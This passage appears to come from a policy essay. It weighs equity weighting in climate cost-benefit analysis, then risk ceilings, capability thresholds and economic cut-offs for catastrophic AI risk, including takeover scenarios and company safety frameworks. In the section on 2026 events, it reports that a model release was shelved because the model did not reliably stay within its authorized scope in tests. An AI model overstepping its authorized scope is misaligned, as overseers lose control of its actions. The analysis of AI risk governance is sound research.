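φ has two opposite effects here. A higher value lowers the social cost of carbon because future people will probably be richer, but raises it because most victims of warming are poorer than the reference person. Prest and colleagues find that the weighted cost first falls and then rises as φ increases. An economist who uses a high φ to justify a low carbon price, but ignores income differences between countries, has applied only half of the argument.

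### Which income is the reference?

Equity-weighted estimates seem to depend heavily on the choice of reference income. *Equity is more important for the social cost of methane than climate* (2021) gives an equity-weighted cost of $8,290 for a tonne of methane in the United States and $134 in sub-Saharan Africa. Critics can reasonably question how useful an estimate is when it varies this much with the analyst's choice of reference income.

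But the reference income works like a currency, and changing it doesn't affect the decision as long as the analyst weights the costs as well. Suppose avoiding a tonne of emissions costs someone who earns $50,000 a year $100, and spares someone who earns $5,000 a loss of $10. With φ at 1.5, the analyst gets:

| Reference income | Weighted cost | Weighted benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
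| $50,000 | $100 | $316 | 3.2 |
| $5,000 | $3.16 | $10 | 3.2 |

Mixing the two rows by comparing the $10 with the $100 would be an error. So would weighting damages at American incomes and then comparing them with costs that poor households pay, though that error runs in the other direction.

Equity weights have a much smaller effect on a worldwide carbon price than the effect Prest and colleagues found. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, ran RICE, the regional version of DICE, with everyone's welfare counted equally, and the best uniform carbon price for 2025 rose by only about 15%. This is partly because poor countries also pay the uniform price, so giving their dollars more weight raises the policy's costs as well as its benefits. Prest and colleagues also used a different model of damages, which may account for some of the difference.

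### Weights that cancel inequality

Lang compared his results with those of the standard approach, which gives more weight to the welfare of rich regions. Many regional models do this, including RICE and REMIND, by using Negishi weights, named after the Japanese economist Takashi Negishi. A region's Negishi weight is the inverse of the value of an extra dollar there:

Negishi weight = (regional income / reference income)^φ

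This is the inverse of the equity weight. With φ at 1.5, an extra dollar does 32 times as much good in a region with a tenth of the reference income, but the model weights that region's welfare by 1/32. The two factors cancel, so an extra dollar counts the same in every region.

Modelers had practical reasons for this. In 1960, Negishi proved that maximizing a suitably weighted sum of everyone's welfare gives the outcome of competitive markets. Without the weights, a model free to move money between regions would move it from rich to poor until incomes were equal, and these large transfers would obscure the climate results. The RICE weights prevent this and produce the same carbon price in every region, so that the world cuts emissions wherever it is cheapest.

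*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) argues that the weights are a key ethical assumption that most users of the models don't know about. Lang also relays Stanton's point that the models are inconsistent, because they give a dollar less weight when it goes to a richer generation but not when it goes to a richer country.

The practical reasons for using Negishi weights are also weaker than they look, because a modeler can forbid transfers between regions without changing the welfare weights, as Lang did. When he also let carbon prices be higher in rich countries than in poor ones, total emissions were 21% lower than with Negishi weights, because rich countries' extra cuts more than offset the smaller cuts in the poorest regions.

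Lang shows that equal weights lead to stricter policy, in the form of a higher best uniform carbon price, only if poorer countries would prefer a higher price than richer ones. In RICE they do, mainly because of Africa, which has the highest damages from an extra tonne and the fastest-growing population. The best price for Africa is more than twice the best price for the United States. Lang compares the Negishi approach to "one dollar, one vote" and equal weights to something close to "one person, one vote".

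Defenders of Negishi weights can answer, as Nordhaus does, that they only describe how markets behave, but then the resulting temperature isn't a recommendation.

### The poorest people in each region

Even a model with a dozen regions treats everyone in Africa as having the average African income. *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues, 2015) splits each of the 12 regions in RICE into five income groups and removes the Negishi weights. It then varies how damage is distributed among these groups while keeping each region's total damage function the same.

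They give an example with two groups of equal size, one earning $4,000 a year and the other $40,000. Climate damage takes 5% of their combined income, or $2,200 for one person from each group. The last column below adds the loss of welfare with φ at 2, the value Dennig and colleagues used, measured against the first row:

| How the damage falls | Poor person loses | Rich person loses | Loss of welfare |
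|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to income | $200 (5%) | $2,000 (5%) | 1 |
| Equally | $1,100 (27.5%) | $1,100 (2.75%) | 6.6 |
| In inverse proportion to income | $2,000 (50%) | $200 (0.5%) | 17 |

In the full model, if damage is proportional to income, the best carbon price is about the same as in RICE with Nordhaus's discounting. If damage is inversely proportional to income, the best price is close to what RICE gives with Stern's much lower discounting, even though Dennig and colleagues kept Nordhaus's parameters. An assumption about who gets hurt within a region can therefore change the best price as much as the choice between Nordhaus's and Stern's discounting.

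The poor may not get richer over time, although the usual argument for discounting is that future people will be richer. If damage is inversely proportional to income, the poorest fifth of Africans don't get richer even under the policy that is optimal in RICE. Under the optimal policy in the more detailed model, the poorest in every region share in economic growth.

How climate damage is distributed between rich and poor is poorly known. Dennig and colleagues think it probably hits the poor disproportionately, but they based this on few studies. One study of tropical storms implies that someone with ten times the income loses about 2.5 times as much. That is between the first two rows of the table, so the comparison with Stern's discounting illustrates a severe case and is not an empirical finding.

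They also tested whether governments could redistribute income instead of cutting emissions further. When damage falls equally, every region would need a 65% tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, to bring the best carbon price back down to Nordhaus's level. Transfers from the four richest regions to everyone in the other eight, however large, could not lower the price that far, because too little of the money would reach the poorest.

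### The foreign aid objection

If an extra dollar does 32 times as much good in a poor country as in a rich one, a rich government that uses this weight in climate policy seems to owe poor countries far more than emission cuts. Yet rich countries as a group spend well under 1% of national income on foreign aid. A government that uses the weight only in climate policy may also help the poor inefficiently, since vaccines or cash could do more for them than an expensive cut in emissions.

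One answer is that rich countries give too little aid, which is no reason to make the same mistake in climate policy. Another is that aid is a gift, while emitters cause the damage from their emissions, and most people think harming someone is worse than declining to help them.

I think this second answer is right, but equity weights can't express it. A flooded house counts the same in a utilitarian sum whether rain or a neighbor caused the flood. Anyone who distinguishes between harm and aid is relying on a principle outside the calculation.

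### Compensation that nobody pays

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis assumes that gains to some people can offset losses to others. Economists usually defend this with the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, under which a policy is worthwhile if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If burning a tonne of coal is worth $300 to Americans and does $200 of damage in Niger, it passes the test even if nobody in Niger is compensated.

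*Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* (Bressler and Heal, 2022) shows that this criterion is mathematically equivalent to using Negishi weights. Applied strictly, the criterion also values lives by what people would pay to protect them, which depends on their income. In 1995, a draft chapter for the IPCC valued a death in a rich country at ten times a death in a poor one. India's environment minister called the approach "absurd and discriminatory", and governments rejected it.

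Within one country, the criterion has two reasonable defenses. The people who pay for a policy may also benefit from it, as with a tax that funds clean water, or the tax system may compensate those who lose. Bressler and Heal argue that neither defense applies to the climate. Americans get all the energy from the fuel they burn and bear only a small part of the damage, and no world government can tax them to compensate people in Niger decades later.

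The same hot countries lose from each additional tonne emitted, which weakens the argument that gains and losses from different policies will balance out and leave every country better off in the long run. Trade and migration spread some of the loss, but Baptista and colleagues estimate that these adjustments lower the worldwide loss by only about 8% in their high-emissions scenario.

Equity weights make the trade fairer, but they don't require anyone to agree to it. With a weight of 32, a $100 loss in Niger still counts as acceptable once Americans gain more than $3,200. Weighting the loss more heavily doesn't answer a person's objection to being harmed without compensation or consent.

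Requiring everyone's consent for climate policy would go too far. Oil exporters could veto emission cuts just as islanders could veto emissions, and people who aren't born yet can't agree to either. It is more plausible to require consent only for the gravest harms, which would then have to be specified.

### Rights as a reason for a limit

Philosophers who defend a limit often start from basic rights. Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that everyone has a right to subsistence, meaning enough food, clean air and clean water to live. Simon Caney argued in *Climate Change, Human Rights and Moral Thresholds* (2010) that climate change threatens the rights to life, health and subsistence, and that these rights set a level below which nobody should fall, whatever others would gain. A limit on warming is one way to keep people from falling below that level.

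Small island states, which campaigned for a 1.5°C limit under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive", have the clearest case for a strict limit on warming. They have contributed very little to the emissions that threaten them, and money for new houses elsewhere wouldn't make up for the loss of their countries.

Rights alone don't determine a temperature limit. By Bressler's mortality estimate, even warming below 2°C kills people, so a strict right not to die from other people's emissions would have ruled out the present climate. Stopping all emissions immediately would also kill people, by cutting off fuel for hospitals, farms and transport. Supporters of a rights-based limit must therefore decide how much risk of a violation is acceptable, just as designers of a chance constraint must choose a probability.

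### Who pays for a strict limit

A strict limit can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Poor households often spend a larger share of their budget on energy, and poor countries need much more of it to build homes, roads and factories. Dennig and colleagues assumed that the cost of cutting emissions is proportional to income, but they note that the best policy would be weaker if the poor paid a larger share of their income than the rich.

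How much the poor pay depends on the policy. Suppose a poor household spends $400 of its $4,000 income on energy, a rich one spends $2,000 of its $40,000, and a carbon tax raises both energy bills by 30%. The tax costs the poor household $120, or 3% of its income, and the rich one $600, or 1.5%. If the government returns the $720 in equal shares, each household receives $360, and the poor one ends up $240 better off. (This ignores any changes in how much energy they use.)

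The same is true between countries. Shue argued in a 1993 paper that the poor should not have to give up subsistence emissions so that the rich can keep luxury emissions. Lang's differentiated carbon prices are one way to put this into practice, and they lead to lower total emissions than a uniform price with Negishi weights.

The energy-cost objection is therefore strong against a limit that everyone must meet on the same terms, but weaker against the limit itself. If rich countries refuse to do more, it becomes a strong objection to the limit too. No policy might then satisfy both a guardrail on climate harm and a guardrail on energy prices for the poor, and relaxing either one would hurt poor people.

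### What 1.5°C and 2°C leave unprotected

Neither temperature limit in the Paris Agreement protects everyone. Even 1.5°C of warming is too much to save the coral reefs that many people depend on for fish and for shelter from waves. The Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets could also collapse at 1.5°C, so low-lying islands could disappear over the following centuries even if the world returned to that limit, which their governments pushed for.

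A 2°C limit leaves more people exposed. Warming that far endangers the mountain glaciers that supply downstream farmers with water in the dry season, and it makes the loss of the ice sheets more likely. Both limits apply to the world average temperature, so neither limits how much any particular group can lose. In Princeton SPIA's *More Aggressive Climate Policies Are Needed to Save the Future Poor* (2015), Marc Fleurbaey, one of Dennig's co-authors, warned that "even at lower temperatures, catastrophes are bound to occur for the most vulnerable populations".

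The world will exceed the islands' limit for decades at least, but islanders can still ask for faster emission cuts, carbon removal and money to adapt. They have a weaker claim to compensation under the Paris Agreement, because governments agreed when they adopted it that its article on loss and damage "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

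## Setting a ceiling on catastrophic AI risk by decision

A guardrail for artificial intelligence would be a risk ceiling, a maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a stated size over a stated period. As with a limit on warming, someone would set it before weighing any benefits. For example, a government might allow each AI company at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a million deaths.

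A ceiling needs all three parts. If a company runs a 1% risk every month, the risk adds up to 11% over a year and 70% over ten years. Recent American laws specify only the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. That definition sets no limit on how likely such an event may be.

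### Ceilings for reactors and airplanes

Regulators of older technologies do set maximum probabilities. The examples below come from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and from Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*:

| Regulator | Harm | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
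| US nuclear | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in a million per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |

The British regulator also has a lower limit, one in a million, below which it considers the risk broadly acceptable. Between its two limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. A single ceiling would give a company just below it no reason to become safer.

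These ceilings depend more on benefits than a pure guardrail would. Behrens and Özcan find that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied their figures from other industries or countries. In one survey, the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Anyone who borrows a figure for AI can therefore choose from a wide range.

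### Compton's three in a million

People who want a precedent for a ceiling on the risk of global catastrophe often cite the Manhattan Project. Its physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might set off an unstoppable reaction in the air or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later discussed this with the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote about it in a 1959 magazine article. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts her article, which said Compton had decided that the project should proceed only if calculations put the chance of catastrophe below three in a million.

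The calculation probably never existed. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the physicists' analysis gave strong arguments against such a reaction but no probability. When Kent asked Hans Bethe, who played a key part in that work, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck's account. Kent infers that Compton did give the number, and that he regarded a risk of about this size as the most he could accept in wartime. The number is therefore evidence of how much risk Compton would tolerate, but not of how dangerous the test was.

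Kent also proposed a ceiling for physics experiments that might destroy the Earth. He concluded that the risk should be no higher than about one in a million billion per year to be consistent with public policy on radiation, even if future generations are given no weight. Compton's figure is three billion times as high, although it applied to a single decision rather than to each year. Kent was responding to physicists who had called a particle collider safe because the risk was at most 2 in 100 million. With six billion people alive, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and no laboratory would call any other experiment with that expected toll safe.

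### A ceiling of 1% a month

*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the research group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government could require each leading AI company to keep the existential risk it incurs below 1% per month. Existential risk here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

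The group explains the 1% with an example whose inputs it calls highly uncertain. The example assumes that companies working at full speed would need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. It also assumes that regulation could lower this chance to around 40% without letting China overtake the United States. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, their combined risk is 42%, which is close to that 40%.

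The AI Futures Project itself calls this ceiling enormously high and compares it with the aviation limit. Per hour, the ceiling is about 14,000 times as high as that limit, and the harm it covers is far greater. The group defends the ceiling by arguing that even 1% may be extremely hard to achieve while AI systems are improving so fast.

But this derivation starts from what the United States could achieve without losing its lead, not from how much risk people should accept. This is like calculating the coolest path still available and then calling its peak the limit on warming. Someone who considers a 40% chance of takeover intolerable has no reason to adopt the ceiling, and would conclude instead that keeping the lead is not worth the risk.

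### Ceilings and capability thresholds

AI companies mostly use a different kind of limit, the capability threshold, which is a level of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI has two such thresholds for cyberattacks. Roughly, a model reaches "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

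Koessler and colleagues set out the difference in 2024. A risk ceiling refers directly to the harm that society cares about, while ability is only a stand-in for it. The risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well potential victims defend themselves. Anterola and colleagues express this for cyberattacks as

expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success.

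Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage, for a total of $100 million a year. An AI model that doubles the success rate adds another $100 million. If its developer restricts access so that only a fifth of the extra harm occurs, the model adds $20 million instead. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so they fall on the same side of any capability threshold.

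However, developers can test a model's capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate how much harm it will cause. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Until risk estimates improved, they wanted the estimates to inform decisions but not determine them.

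Later guidance has moved partway towards this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, among works that connect capability thresholds to quantitative risk levels and scenarios. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to set their own measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and allows them to add risk estimates.

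Company policies still mostly lack probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes the phrase "meaningful uplift", which companies use for AI assistance with biological weapons. The phrase identifies a real concern, but nobody can enforce it consistently without a number.

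Anterola and colleagues tried to supply such numbers. For cyberattacks, they built a model of expected harm, though they describe its inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to justify any figure. For AI that automates AI research, they abandoned expected harm as the measure and based their threshold on whether progress breaks from its previous trend.

### Working backwards from the ceiling

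The tolerable windows approach starts with limits on harm and cost and works backwards to the emissions that respect them. Nobody appears to have carried out the whole procedure for AI, so the following correspondence is an inference from the two fields:

| Climate | AI |
|---|---|
| Limit on warming | Ceiling on the probability of catastrophe |
| Emissions corridor | Capability thresholds |
| Limit on the cost of emission cuts | Limit on the benefits people forgo |
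| No admissible path | Halt to development |

The method for deriving capability thresholds from the ceiling is essentially the one Koessler and colleagues recommend. A regulator chooses the ceiling, and analysts trace how an AI system could lead to the harm. They then look for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the ceiling, given certain safeguards. That level becomes the threshold, and developers can choose how they develop AI below it.

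AI models can each stay below a capability threshold and together exceed the risk ceiling, just as an emissions path can stay inside an emissions corridor and still break a guardrail. Suppose the ceiling for all AI systems together is 1%, and each model below the threshold carries a 0.2% risk. One such model is acceptable, but ten carry a combined risk of about 2% if the risks are independent. Regulators would have to divide the ceiling among companies and models, or lower the threshold whenever another developer caught up.

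The cost guardrail would limit how much people give up for safety, such as through delayed medicines or more expensive services. The closest existing model is *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), which combines a ceiling on monthly risk with a deadline: no level of AI ability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline represents the lead over a rival country rather than lost benefits, but it plays the same role as the cost guardrail.

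In Gan's main scenario, the final AI system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did safety research. Safety research must therefore halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power is devoted to it, so the whole reduction takes about 17 months. Development may last at most 30 months, which is the 18 months it would take at full speed plus the permitted delay of 12 months. If safety research were only half as productive, the reduction would take 34 months, and no path could satisfy both the ceiling and the time limit.

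One policy that can meet both limits is to put all computing power into safety research first and then follow the normal development path. Computing power keeps growing, so a company that starts late can follow the same path with a smaller share of it and continue safety research with the rest. At the lowest research productivity for which this works, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. At Gan's central value for research productivity, they lose 4.1% under the version with the smallest loss. A cost guardrail of 10% would therefore exclude the policy in the first case and allow it in the second.

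These numbers are illustrations based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, but they show that whether the window is empty depends on how productive safety research is. Nobody has measured that productivity in these terms.

If no path satisfies both guardrails, continuing AI development would break the ceiling and halting it would break the cost guardrail, so a halt follows only if the ceiling takes priority. A halt to development would remove only the danger from building stronger systems. Existing systems could still cause a catastrophe, so a very strict ceiling might require their developers to withdraw them too.

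### A probability that nobody can measure

The analogy with climate policy is weakest in the quantity the ceiling limits. Scientists measure warming, and independent groups can check each other's results, but the probability of an AI catastrophe can only be estimated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it, and that each estimate reflects one person's view of how hard AI is to control and how well governments will respond.

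These views differ by orders of magnitude. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median forecaster with a strong track record put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%. The AI Futures Project's example uses a 75% chance of a takeover during 18 months of full-speed development. The gap is partly because a takeover need not mean extinction, and because the 75% assumes that very rapid progress is already under way. But AI risk has no equivalent of a temperature measurement that could show which estimate is closer.

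A year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that a company had respected the ceiling. If the true risk is 1% a month, which is the proposed ceiling, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for a year is 89%. If the risk is 5% a month, the chance is still 54%.

The result also depends on how a regulator combines conflicting estimates. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median is 1% but the average is 3.7%, so the company could be near the ceiling or far above it, depending on which the regulator uses. Companies would also have a strong incentive to obtain low estimates. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure the assessors, and warns that a badly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to manipulate.

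Limits on warming also involve uncertain probabilities, such as a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C. But climate scientists calculate those from models they can test against more than a century of observations, and there are no comparable models or observations for an AI takeover.

With so much uncertainty, who has to prove compliance can matter more than where the ceiling is set. In the nuclear industry, the operator has to show that its plant is safe. If an AI company had to prove that its risk was below one in a million, it probably couldn't, and the ceiling would amount to a ban. But the ceiling might never stop anything if the government had to prove that the company exceeded it.

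Some campaigners therefore prefer red lines, which prohibit particular systems or uses outright. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces this idea to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Regulators can enforce a red line without estimating a probability, but they still need a precise definition of what is forbidden. Whoever sets a red line also needs some reason to think that what it forbids is dangerous enough to ban.

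### What the limits did in 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies. Anterola and colleagues report that nine contained conditions for halting a model's release and eight for halting its development.

In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy also dropped the cyberattack category, for which the old policy had never set an exact threshold.

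Anthropic's case for the change has some force. The company describes safety as a collective action problem because the total risk depends on several developers. If one of them pauses and the others don't, the world may lose a careful competitor and gain little safety. But the new condition works like the safe minimum standard's exception for unacceptable costs, and the company that would bear the cost decides when it is too high.

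OpenAI's cyber threshold had more effect. In August 2026, the company said it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and paused whatever internal work on the model didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. It gave the model that rating on September 1 and began releasing it two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The threshold interrupted some work and led to conditions on the release, but didn't prevent it.

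Restricting access can be a sensible response, since it lowers the number of people who could use the model for attacks. But a Critical rating describes what the model can do. It doesn't measure the probability of a catastrophe after the restrictions, so nobody can tell from it whether the release would have met a particular risk ceiling.

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the model's planned October release because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI made this decision itself and could reverse it.

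### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

An AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that had no say in building the system. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the people affected as one of the tests a risk may have to pass. They also note that a ceiling for AI may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because AI companies serve customers everywhere. They consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set the ceiling, but an American regulator answers to a country with only about 4% of the world's population.

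Leaving the choice to developers would be even harder to justify. Kent objected when the managers of a particle collider relied on the personal risk criteria of the physicists they consulted. He wanted people to agree on acceptable risks well before anyone proposed an experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part.

OpenAI accepts part of this argument, saying in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes should settle such choices. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that in a framework OpenAI had put before policymakers, threshold definitions and measurement methods were much less developed than the provisions on preemption, which would let federal rules override state laws. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposes that the government set binding safety standards on a fixed cycle and accredit the organizations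 that check compliance.

These proposals would give Americans, but no one else, more control over the risk. A purely national ceiling could even make other people less safe. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a ceiling in the leading country lowers the risk from that country's own AI from 75% to 65% if one ignores its rival. When the rival keeps racing, the same ceiling raises the worldwide probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader mainly at the end, when its systems are most dangerous, which gives the rival time to build equally dangerous ones.

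That result depends on illustrative inputs and on the assumption that the danger ends once the first country safely completes development. A limit can still reduce risk in the same model, where a 36-month pause that both countries respect lowers the probability of catastrophe to 2.3%. An international ceiling could therefore be more legitimate and more effective than a national one, if each country can check that the other complies.

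*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty for this purpose. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of systems above a certain amount of computing power, and could pause a system's development if its risk was unacceptable. The treaty's members would still have to agree on what "unacceptable" means. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union declared that they intended to identify thresholds for severe AI risks, but they did not agree on a number.

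Requiring everyone's consent is as unworkable for AI as for climate policy, because a country that wants AI medicine soon and a neighbor that objects to any risk of extinction could block each other. If only the gravest harms required consent, risks that threaten all countries would need broad international agreement, and national governments could decide on smaller ones. Choosing which harms require consent is a judgment about fairness that risk estimates cannot settle.

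People also can't meaningfully consent to a risk they don't know about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that even European law may leave serious AI incidents unreported, and gives a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal as an example of the danger. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* reports that fewer than 30% of the countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for sharing information about AI risks across borders.

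## Setting the level of catastrophic AI risk by optimization

A regulator who sets a risk ceiling decides how much danger is acceptable before looking at what AI could do for people. An economist would start with the benefits and work out how much risk they are worth. In the simplest version, society should accept a new AI system if

(1 − δ) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI.

Here δ is the probability that the system kills everyone, and death counts as zero welfare. The largest acceptable risk, or cut-off, is then

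δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI).

If a successful system doubled welfare, the cut-off would be 50%. At that risk, people would gain nothing from AI on balance, so the cut-off is a break-even point rather than a target. A developer who could cheaply reduce a risk from 40% to 5% should do so, even though 40% is already below the cut-off.

### Wealth against survival

To use this rule, an economist has to compare the value of higher consumption with the value of being alive. The Stanford economist Charles Jones does so in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version, Jones 2024). He starts from a typical US value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

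The following one-period illustration uses his welfare function. Suppose AI either kills everyone or multiplies everyone's consumption by 55. The welfare from a year of life is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−φ) / (1−φ), or ū + ln c if φ = 1.

Today's consumption, c, equals 1, and the constant ū is set so that a year of life at that level is worth six. φ is the elasticity of marginal utility used in the climate models, and it also measures risk aversion when outcomes are uncertain.

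With φ at 1 (logarithmic utility), ū is 6. Welfare rises from 6 to 6 + ln 55, or about 10, so the cut-off is 1 − 6/10 = 40%. With φ at 2, ū is 7, and welfare rises only from 6 to 6.98, so the cut-off is 14%.

| φ | Welfare at 55 times today's consumption | Acceptable risk | Acceptable risk for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 40% | Anything short of certain death |
| 1.5 | 7.7 | 22% | 25% |
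| 2 | 7.0 | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 8% | 8% |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When φ is 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second adds 0.25, and all further doublings together add another 0.25. Once people are a few times richer than today, further consumption growth from AI would therefore add very little welfare to justify a risk of death.

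A high φ weakens the case for cutting emissions in DICE but strengthens the case for caution here, in both cases because extra money matters less to richer people. Climate economists don't agree on the value of φ either, and have used figures from 1 to 2.

The cut-off also differs between people. With φ at 2, someone who consumes half the average would accept a 28% risk for a 55-fold gain, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 7%. Jones concludes that poorer people generally have more reason to take the gamble. Any single cut-off for the world is therefore a compromise between people who would accept different risks.

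### Jones's own cut-offs

The factor of 55 comes from Jones's first model, in which AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year people use it. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption (10%/1%). With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises from six to ten only after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a total risk of 33%. (This is lower than 40% because Jones asks when to stop, while 40% is the risk at which a gamble would just break even.) With φ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total risk of 4%.

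If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the point.

In his second model, the extinction risk comes all at once, when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and people may also live twice as long. These are the cut-offs:

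| φ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When φ is 2, the cut-offs without longer lives are well below the 14% in the illustration. The illustration assumes that consumption would stay at today's level forever without AI. But people will get richer without AI too, and at 2% growth a year, consumption rises 55-fold in about 200 years. AI would bring that wealth sooner, whereas extinction would be permanent.

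When φ is near 1, infinite wealth raises the cut-off more than longer lives do, but when φ is 2 or 3, longer lives raise it far more. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do, and they are the same kind of good that people stand to lose. In the one-period illustration with φ at 2, the cut-off would rise from 14% to 57% if AI also doubled the length of life.

But Jones assumes that AI halves mortality, without deriving this from anything. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each individual faces the same risk either way. Many people consider extinction much worse, and Jones acknowledges that their view could lead to lower cut-offs.

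### Counting future generations

Extinction would prevent all future lives, so counting those lives might seem certain to lower the acceptable risk. In the one-period illustration it changes nothing, because future people share in the gain as well as the loss. It matters once the world would grow richer anyway. For infinite consumption without longer lives, and φ above 1, Jones's cut-off is

δ* = 1 / (1 + (φ−1)v) × 1 / (1 + (φ−1)g/d).

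Here v is the value of a year of life, g is normal growth, and d is an effective discount rate that combines impatience, births and deaths. With φ at 2, v at 6, and both g and d at 2%, the cut-off is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%. Lowering d to 0.55% reduces the cut-off to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as d does, because AI making people rich sooner matters less when the distant future counts for more.

If AI also halves mortality, the same reduction in the discount rate raises the cut-off to 91%. The cut-off is this high partly because lower mortality adds people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so the population grows half a percentage point faster every year and after 500 years is about 12 times as large as it would otherwise be. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, he finds that doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%. A supporter of strict limits could reply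 that medicine might deliver the longer lives later, without the risk.

### Why another model gives 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter result with a similar method. Their main case assumes that φ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. Under these assumptions, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. This maximum rises to 45% with logarithmic utility and falls to about one in 87,000 when φ is 2.

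Growiec and Prettner's main result is far below Jones's mostly because they place a much higher value on life. The growth rates and φ can't explain the gap. They set welfare to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their cut-offs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With φ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, or $17 million at Jones's figure for average consumption. Using Jones's value of six years' consumption in their main case raises the cut-off from 0.28% to about 16%.

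Anyone who relies on the 0.28% therefore has to defend that valuation, which is about 70 times the one implied by American safety policy. A higher valuation might be right for the end of humanity, since the usual one is based on small risks to individuals. But Growiec and Prettner's valuation comes from their choice of a zero point, not from evidence about how people value survival.

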